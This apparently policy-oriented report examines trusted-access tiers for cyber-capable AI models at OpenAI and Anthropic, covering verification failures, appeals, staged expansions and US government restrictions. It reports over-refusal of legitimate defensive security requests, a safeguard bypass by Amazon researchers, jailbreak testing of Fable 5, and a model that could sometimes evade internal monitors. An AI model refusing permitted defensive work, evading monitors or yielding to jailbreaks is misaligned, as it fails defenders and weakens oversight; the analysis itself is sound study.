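A developer has little choice about refusing residents of a country whose documents it can't check or that it can't legally serve, but it has more choice about keeping individuals out of the upper tiers. A solo researcher has no employer who can supervise their work and answer for misuse. But a bug hunter with ten years of careful reports may well be a safer user than an approved company's new employee, whom the developer has never checked.

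Verification rules don't clearly cover some people's identity documents. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a Russian citizen who was born in Estonia and has always lived there describes buying a €94 security key and then failing to get a photo of an Estonian residence permit accepted. The error message didn't make clear whether the photo or the type of document was the problem. Anthropic accepts government photo IDs from most countries, but its examples of accepted IDs don't include residence permits.

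In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, the first poster had been in OpenAI's program since April on a work account that couldn't use the stricter login setting. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal email address. The user opened a new account, completed the identity check and got a message saying the account was unverified or ineligible. Someone in the other thread claims that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts. OpenAI's help pages don't mention such a rule, but if it exists, support's advice could not have worked.

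Researchers without an institution face a similar problem outside security. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that give academics access to frontier AI. In eight or nine of them, the public terms don't clearly show how someone without an institution could use the award as intended. That count includes unclear cases, and the evidence is indirect because these programs are not security tiers.

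### The OpenAI verification fault

On August 19, 2026, some Daybreak Blue users found that their approval had disappeared. One user in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had completed verification on August 11, another had been approved for more than a month, and a third had had access for one day. OpenAI's verification page treated them as new applicants. Several said they had received no warning.

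OpenAI replied in the thread that "a limited set of users" had lost access because of a technical issue and would have to verify again, and said it had emailed them instructions. It apologized for removing their access and called the fault "our error". However, it reviews the new applications under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee that anyone will regain access.

One possible explanation, which OpenAI hasn't given, is that the fault had let people through without a complete check. OpenAI would then have had a safety reason to remove them and start again, and some of those it later refused may have been people it should never have approved.

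Only individual users have described what happened next. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reports that support staff blamed the fault for the lost access and told the user to reapply. The new application failed. Support then said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new outcome, which it called a "definitive eligibility result". Another user describes three failed attempts, after which the system would not start a fourth.

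These posts can't be used to estimate how many people OpenAI wrongly refused. Users who verified again without trouble had little reason to write about it, and at least one complaint appears in two threads. The fault doesn't explain every complaint. One user had lost access in early July because their paid plan lapsed, then bought a new plan as instructed and failed verification with the same documents OpenAI had accepted before.

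### Reasons and appeals

These users received the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time," which covers two different problems. Trying again may help an applicant whose photo was blurry, but not one whose account is ineligible. Users who think there has been a mistake are told to contact support, but support staff can't change the result.

One applicant in the failed-verification thread recorded the data passing between their browser and OpenAI's servers. The account and plan appeared as eligible both before and after the check, but the verification appeared as failed. The applicant acknowledged that this didn't prove Persona had approved them, and asked only whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly. By their account, support kept replying that it couldn't override results, disclose reasons, or offer retries or appeals. If a recording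 error caused the failure, a support process like this would not find it.

Anthropic offers somewhat more recourse. An applicant who has used up their attempts at the identity check can ask Anthropic to review the case, and the owner of a banned account can appeal to its safeguards team. For someone who passes the identity check but fails the legitimacy review, the program's guide describes only the option to reapply after seven days. The guide includes no promise of reasons for the refusal, though Anthropic may ask for more information before it decides.

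A fair procedure would start by telling refused applicants why they were refused. A broad category would usually be enough, such as an unreadable document, an unsupported region or a certificate the developer could not confirm. Detailed reasons would help attackers improve their next application. If the developer suspects fraud, it could withhold the details and have a second person review the case.

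That reviewer needs a deadline and the power to change the result. Anthropic publishes target times for its two lower tiers, but OpenAI gives none for individuals. When a user has lost access through the developer's fault, a person should look at the original application before sending the user back through an automated check.

Human review of appeals would be practical, but it would let in some attackers. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 applicants, the check refused 499 legitimate applicants and 18 attackers. If all 517 appealed and each appeal took an hour, one reviewer would need about three months. If the reviewer decided nine in ten cases correctly, about 449 legitimate applicants would get in, along with about two more attackers, roughly doubling the number of attackers admitted. Appeals should therefore require new evidence, such as a reference the reviewer can call.

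The developer should also publish how many applicants it refuses, by country, type of applicant and reason, and how often it reverses a refusal on appeal. A high reversal rate would be a sign that the first check is too crude. Lavinda suggests that academic programs track how many recipients get clearance to use their award and how long they wait to first use it. The same figures would be useful here, because an approval that a team can't use for two months is not much better than a refusal.

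### What a wrong refusal costs

How much a refusal harms a defender depends on what they do next. Several forum users moved to Anthropic's program, which approved them, so they probably lost little more than time. Two developers with separate checks reduce the damage from either one's wrongful refusals, but they also give attackers a second chance to get access.

A defender who finds no other program has to work under default safeguards. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for malware analysis.

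The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had authorization, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed the claim of authorization from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. The result about authorization is still a good argument for tiers, because an honest defender needs some way to prove their authorization outside the chat.

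The problem persisted in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. Using AI, they finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually have taken.

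Default safeguards caused this block, not a refused application, and it turned out fairly well. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face stresses that it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. But it had the staff and hardware to switch models during an attack, and a small hospital probably has neither.

Rob T. Lee, formerly chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, concludes, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The intrusion lasted about four days, while Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks. A company that applies after an attack begins may therefore not get an answer until much of the damage is done. Defenders should apply early and also keep an open-weight model ready.

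When honest defenders move to an open-weight model, the developer loses the examples of ordinary security work that it needs to tell such work apart from attacks.

A refusal can also leave a flaw unfixed. Refusing one researcher makes little difference to Firefox, because many other people are looking for its flaws, but a small software library with a single volunteer maintainer may have nobody else looking. Public models can still search the library's source code, but the maintainer may not be able to confirm which findings are real. The most harmful false rejections may therefore be of people with few credentials, who are the most likely to fail a legitimacy review.

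Security leaders made a broader version of this argument in June, when the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 of them signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, and that prominent security leaders warned that it would weaken cyber defenses. The government made this decision, not Anthropic, but losing the model affects a defender in much the same way.

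### Choosing who can compete

Selective access also affects which security companies succeed. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). One was CrowdStrike, which sells security software. A competitor left off the list had to do without the model, however good its engineers were. Axios called the AI companies "kingmakers" because advantage in cybersecurity, which used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to models. By June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, but it still chose who received it.

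Approval has also become a selling point. The security company Elisity, which makes software that divides networks into small zones to contain intruders, advertises that it was the first vendor in its field to announce its participation in the Cyber Verification Program. The approval covers its own security team's use of Claude, but customers may mistake it for a judgment on Elisity's product.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a conflict of interest, because both offer their own security tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new AI security tool sends cybersecurity stocks tumbling* reported that shares in security companies fell immediately after Anthropic launched a code scanner in February. According to Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, the software company JFrog lost nearly a quarter of its value in one session, and CrowdStrike fell too. Forrester thought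 the reaction was partly justified and partly excessive, and pointed out that AI companies now sell tools to find flaws that their own coding assistants may have introduced.

The conflict became more concrete on August 21, when Anthropic began running its Claude Security scans on Mythos 5. Anthropic's verification program didn't add Mythos models until October 6. For about six weeks, a company with a competing scanner apparently needed a place in Project Glasswing or a partnership with Anthropic to use the same model.

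Anthropic had a safety reason for this, since Claude Security's customers can't direct the model. But a competitor could build a scanner with the same limits. Anthropic now accepts applications for such products, but applicants have to tell it what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it, which is information companies don't normally give a competitor.

Axios doesn't report any case in which a developer refused a rival for commercial reasons. Outsiders couldn't easily recognize one, because an applicant who gets no reasons can't tell a commercial refusal from a safety decision. Developers could reduce suspicion by separating reviewers from product staff, publishing approval rates for competitors, and letting an outside body hear competitors' appeals.

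The objection also comes from outside the security industry. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies, and diverts money and attention from fixing weak systems. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If the estimate is right, any one model gives its developer this power only briefly, but the developer regains it with each new model.

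Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the government to lead instead, because they consider the companies' programs too limited. That would reduce the commercial conflict of interest but give officials the same power over who may compete. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the government was already making these decisions.

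### How the companies respond

Both companies have tried to reach defenders who can't pay or would struggle to qualify. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to defenders without large budgets, a thousand times what it earlier offered states and utilities after attacks on US water systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* lists local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among the recipients. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also describes a pilot that combines access with training for state and local security staff, because many would otherwise struggle to use the models well.

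Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations through Project Glasswing.

Credits cover the cost of access but don't make a user eligible for it. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Credits help people, but they also increase the developer's influence over the field, because the developer chooses who gets them.

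OpenAI's Patch the Planet avoids some of this by paying researchers to find flaws in open-source projects and make sure they are fixed. More than 30 projects have joined, including Python and cURL, and a five-day sprint produced dozens of completed fixes. OpenUK, which represents the open-technology sector in Britain, considers it the only part of OpenAI's effort that gives maintainers themselves the capability, but says it is small compared with the commercial tiers.

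Developers can also reach small organizations through partner companies. Anthropic is helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their products, and OpenAI has a partner program for companies that serve outside customers. A water utility could then benefit from a restricted model through software it already uses, without applying for access. This is probably the quickest way to help small organizations, but it makes the security companies more dependent on the developer, which can withdraw the model or launch a competing product.

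OpenAI and Anthropic could best answer the charge of favoritism by publishing objective criteria and approving everyone who meets them, because a rival that was refused could then cite the criteria it met. Neither company does this. OpenAI publishes no full list of criteria, and meeting Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access doesn't guarantee approval.

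## How access has been widened stage by stage

Anthropic and OpenAI are both vague about when they will widen a program. Since February 2026, each has made several expansion decisions, which give more users, or less restricted users, access to a model or capability. Their announcements usually include a reason and some evidence, but rarely a test that the program had to pass first.

### From 50 organizations to open applications at Anthropic

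Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a deliberately small group, then expanded access four times. As Nolan reported, selected companies got access on April 7, and about 50 organizations had it that month. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before similar models became public or reached attackers.

| Date (2026) | Who gained access | Reason given | Evidence published | Condition announced beforehand |
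|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, to Mythos Preview | A major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people | Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws | None for the expansion, though each new member had to meet security requirements |
| June 9 | The public, to Fable 5 | Bring advanced AI to as many users as possible, quickly and safely | Results of attempts to break the safeguards | Safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse |
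| August 21 | Claude Security's enterprise customers, to scans by Mythos 5 | Reach more defenders without giving them direct access | An argument about risk, without test results | None |
| October 6 | Applicants who qualify for one of three tiers, to Mythos 5.1 | Defenders need the most powerful tools | Entry requirements for each tier | None, though Anthropic had announced the plan in August |

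Anthropic presents these as its own decisions, though the first followed several weeks of work with partners, software maintainers and the US government. The new organizations came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

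The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that Mythos Preview helps defenders, but they are little help in judging whether another 150 organizations could keep the model out of the wrong hands. Anthropic relied on its security requirements for that, but the announcement doesn't list them or mention the unauthorized use that Bloomberg had reported six weeks earlier.

The public release on June 9 had the clearest advance condition of the four. In April, Anthropic had said it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On June 2, it wrote that it had not yet developed them. A week later, Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

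The two statements are easier to reconcile if they refer to different things. Under the June 2 post, safeguards had to be both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong but deliberately broad, so the public got most of the model's abilities but not the hacking skills that had worried Anthropic in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the release this way. Still, readers of the April condition could not have predicted this outcome, and because the condition included no measurement, only Anthropic could say when it had met it.

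Anthropic published more evidence for this step than for the others. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. An external partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic still released the model, arguing that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It said it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

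Later that month the US government had both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for a time. The next expansion, in August, let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without letting them prompt it. From October, organizations could apply for a Mythos model instead of waiting for Anthropic to pick them. That was a large change in principle, because Anthropic had estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and its 200 or so partners were at most one in a thousand of those.

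### From a pilot to GPT-6 Cyber at OpenAI

OpenAI began with a pilot on February 5. Individuals could verify their identity, while teams that wanted more permissive models needed an invitation. OpenAI expected to change the program based on what it learned from early participants.

| Date (2026) | Who gained access | Reason given | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for a smaller vetted group | Prepare for stronger models due within months | OpenAI's code scanner had contributed to fixing over 3,000 serious flaws |
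| May 7 | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure, to a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Support specialized work and learn from it | Sample answers at different levels of access |
| August 10 | Approved users of Daybreak Blue and Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red | Defenders have a narrowing window to prepare | Refusal and hacking tests |
| September 3 | The public, to GPT-6 Astra with default safeguards | Make the benefits of AI broadly accessible | Tests of jailbreaks, rule-breaking and monitoring |
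| November 5 | Selected Daybreak Red customers, to GPT-6 Cyber | Help security teams find and fix flaws with a model that stays within their instructions | Flaws found in Firefox and Linux, and a system card |

The April announcement is a little disappointing as a report on a pilot because it includes no figures for misuse, wrongful refusals or failed identity checks among the early participants, although OpenAI had said it would learn from them. OpenAI did say it believed its current safeguards were good enough for broad use of its current models, and that more permissive models needed tighter control.

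In May, OpenAI came closer to stating a condition for widening access. It expected access to broaden with improvements in the verification of people and organizations, limits on approved uses, and monitoring for misuse, but it set no target for any of them. It widened the program in August before all of these improvements were in place. It planned to require hardware keys from September and to introduce better monitoring "in the coming weeks". It also postponed GPT-5.6-Cyber's system card, so customers had the model before outsiders could read the full evaluation. OpenAI's November announcement of GPT-6 Cyber linked to a system card.

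The day after the August expansion, OpenAI began offering both tiers through Amazon Bedrock, according to its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). In April it had warned of possible limits on access through other companies' platforms, where it might see less of who was using a model and why. Adding a sales channel can therefore widen access even if the eligibility rules stay the same.

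OpenAI's program has grown, but each new permissive model has started with a small group. GPT-6 Cyber first went to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, Johnson reported, although many more organizations already had approval for Red. OpenAI plans to extend it to all Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Starting small is sensible because the vetting used for last spring's model may not be enough for one that is much better at hacking.

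### What triggers a restriction, and what ends one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

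OpenAI's trusted-access tier for cybersecurity began as one of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, along with safety training, monitoring and enforcement. This coding model, released on February 5, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High, according to the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious and called it the first model that "hits" High, Fortune (2026) reported.

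Suspicion was also enough to trigger the next restriction. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
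- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

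OpenAI's capability rating determines how strong a model's safeguards must be, not who may use it. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, yet it offers Astra to everyone and GPT-6 Cyber to a select group. GPT-6 Cyber refuses less and, in OpenAI's tests, does better on most cybersecurity tasks, but the rating doesn't reflect either difference. The rating also can't be what ends a restriction, because a model doesn't become less capable over time. A restriction can be lifted only if the safeguards improve or if it stops being useful, for instance because attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

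OpenAI has a standard for the safeguards but has not published a pass mark. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and classifiers should catch some of the rest. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't establish whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed the release, so the company's leadership has to decide.

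Some of the published evidence counted against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this on launch day. It judged that Astra's better behavior in other tests outweighed the problem. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check the judgment against a rule written beforehand.

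Anthropic's posts on these expansions are no more specific. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold where they pose significant risks, but it didn't say what test result would have shown the safeguards to be inadequate.

A developer can reasonably restrict a model on suspicion but require stronger evidence before releasing it. That requirement would mean more if the developer wrote it down beforehand. For example, before admitting 5,000 more organizations, a developer could commit to testing its checks with false applications and postponing the expansion if more than 5% passed. It could set a similar limit on how long its staff take to notice misuse planted by testers. Both companies already announce dates in advance when they tighten their login rules, so they can clearly plan ahead.

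### What a restricted stage can teach

Early partners can reveal abilities that laboratory tests miss, because they use the model on large, messy systems that the developer has never seen. The security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so this shows the model at its best rather than what a typical customer should expect.

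A restricted stage is also a good way to find mistaken refusals. Professionals notice when a model refuses ordinary parts of their job, and they can explain why the work is legitimate. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests, and OpenAI trained its successor to refuse much less.

Partners can also show what limits the benefit to defenders. By June, Anthropic had learned that its partners were struggling less with finding flaws than with verifying, reporting and fixing them all, so it planned to shift its support toward those tasks. A benchmark would not have revealed this, because the delay was in other organizations.

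There have also been operational faults. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and a verification error removed some people from Daybreak Blue. A developer would much rather discover such problems with a few hundred or a few thousand users than with millions.

Developers learn much less from a restricted stage about the safeguards that the public will get. Approved users work with reduced safeguards, so they rarely test the default ones, and most aren't trying to break anything. A year of trouble-free use by Glasswing's partners would not have shown whether Fable 5's classifiers could stop a determined attacker. Anthropic had to pay people to attack the classifiers to find that out.

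### Why a clean record says little about the public

If a developer watches 3,000 approved users, who act independently, and finds no misuse, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of misuse is below about one in 1,000. If each user had a probability *p* of misusing the model, the chance of seeing no misuse would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%.

Applied to 100 million users, a rate of 0.1% would still allow 100,000 misusers. The true number could be far lower, but the clean record can't show that it is. A quick way to get the limit is to divide three by the number of users observed:

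| Users observed without misuse | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Misusers this allows among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The developer would have to observe three million users without a case of misuse to bring the limit down to 100 misusers, and no program that vets its members closely will get that large.

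Even these limits are too optimistic. They hold only if the developer notices every case. If it notices only half, the first limit doubles to 0.2%, or 200,000 people. Users in the same company also aren't independent, since they share a security policy and often a manager, so 3,000 people at 200 organizations provide less information than 3,000 strangers.

The larger problem is that vetted users aren't a representative sample of the public, because the vetting is supposed to remove attackers. Better vetting therefore makes a clean record among approved users weaker evidence about everyone else. The check in the earlier invented example admitted 10% of malicious applicants and 95% of legitimate ones. If 0.1% of its approved users were malicious, about 0.94% of its applicants must have been. If the public resembled those applicants, 100 million users could include more than 900,000 malicious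 ones. But the public may not resemble them, since some attackers never apply to a program that asks for a passport.

Public users get stronger safeguards, so most misusers might achieve nothing. But tests of those safeguards can't rule out some successes. If 1,000 hours of attacks produce no universal jailbreak, and every hour has the same chance of success, the 95% upper confidence limit is three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 misusers trying for one hour each would succeed about 300 times. Bug hunters are probably more skilled than the average misuser, so 300 is probably too high. But one jailbreak may be enough for many misusers if the person who finds it posts it online.

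To learn about the public, a developer would have to observe it, for example by giving a new model, with its default safeguards, to a randomly chosen 1% of ordinary accounts a few weeks before the rest. Random selection would make the group representative, at least until attackers started buying the chosen accounts. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in stages on its subscription plans, but it did so because it expected high demand, and API users had full access from the first day.

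### How much the head start has achieved

The main argument for a restricted stage is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. The companies have reported finding large numbers of flaws, but have published fewer figures on how many have been fixed. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 vulnerabilities by July, for example, but that count doesn't show how many they repaired.

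OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives a more useful set of figures for Patch the Planet, its project for open-source software. It covers 65 software projects:

| Stage | Number | Share of issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 1,885 | 100% |
| Fixes written and tested | 661 | 35% |
| Fixes the maintainers accepted | 458 | 24% |

Fewer than three quarters of the flaws may remain open, because some of the issues may be false alarms or duplicates and one fix can resolve several. Work on recent findings has probably only begun. But this project has expert reviewers and funding, and a volunteer who receives the same reports without that help would presumably do worse.

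Other figures are more encouraging. TestingCatalog reported that by June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from OpenAI's code scanner as fixed, and the system had automatically detected over 500,000 more fixes. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla started releasing fixes soon after it received the reports, which suggests that large, well-staffed projects can keep up.

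Anthropic opened applications for Mythos models on October 6. Two days later, introducing its Cyber Mission, a program for critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". If the only reason to restrict the models had been to give defenders a head start, this shortfall would have been an argument for waiting. But waiting would also have had a drawback, because defenders outside Glasswing couldn't use the head start until they got access.

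The head start is likely to end between December 2026 and June 2027, based on Anthropic's estimate in June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Anthropic also warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI reached a Critical rating by September, which suggests that the estimate was, if anything, too long for the closest rival. It is too early to judge the estimate for the many others. The most important date is when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

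By then, users need to have installed the accepted fix, because published fixes help attackers work out what was wrong with the old version. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools. An attacker with a model this capable could work through the fixed flaws and attack everyone who hasn't updated. An extra month of restricted access therefore helps a browser maker that can update its users within days much more than it helps a hospital whose equipment gets updates once a year.

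## Whether tiers can support government approval of frontier models

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models by legal order and to OpenAI's by request. Until then, the two companies had mostly made such decisions themselves. A government that reviews models regularly will want an option between a ban and a full release, and trusted-access tiers are the obvious candidate.

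### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, effective immediately, requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Project Glasswing's vetted partners also lost access to Mythos 5.

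The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is correct, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

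Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Other agencies had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export license. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

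The order was binding, but its legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. Inside the United States, export law restricts the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable 5 user sends prompts and receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It might argue that access amounts to release because a user could copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay considers that a stretch, and a lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order on similar grounds. If a court agreed, the government would lose its quickest way to restrict a model that runs on a company's own servers.

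The government restored access in steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Nobody had planned it, but access for vetted organizations became an intermediate step toward public access.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on how it releases future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

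### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

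OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list. But Fortune (2026) also described the first users as customers the government had approved, so officials probably had a say over each one. OpenAI didn't name the companies, and neither it nor the government published the standard officials applied.

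OpenAI cooperated but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders, among others. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its own rules didn't require such a narrow launch. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the government cleared the model and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9. The restricted stage lasted 13 days.

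No published order required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. A request is hard to refuse when the official making it can impose a license requirement the next day, especially if a court might take months to decide whether that requirement was lawful.

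### The voluntary review

The voluntary route comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, before either intervention. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

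The order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that federal leverage could make the voluntary review an industry standard in practice.

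The White House finished the detailed framework in August and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Various officials share the review. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the public product, but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

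*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same in mid-October. Conner adds that it was unclear whether companies in the program could still share models with foreign governments. This uncertainty is a practical problem because a foreign government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the model's public release.

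### What the law requires

The EU recognizes access tiers as a safety measure but doesn't require them. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives staged access as an example of a measure that developers of the riskiest models can take. For instance, a developer can limit a model to vetted users, then widen access gradually while monitoring how people use it. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

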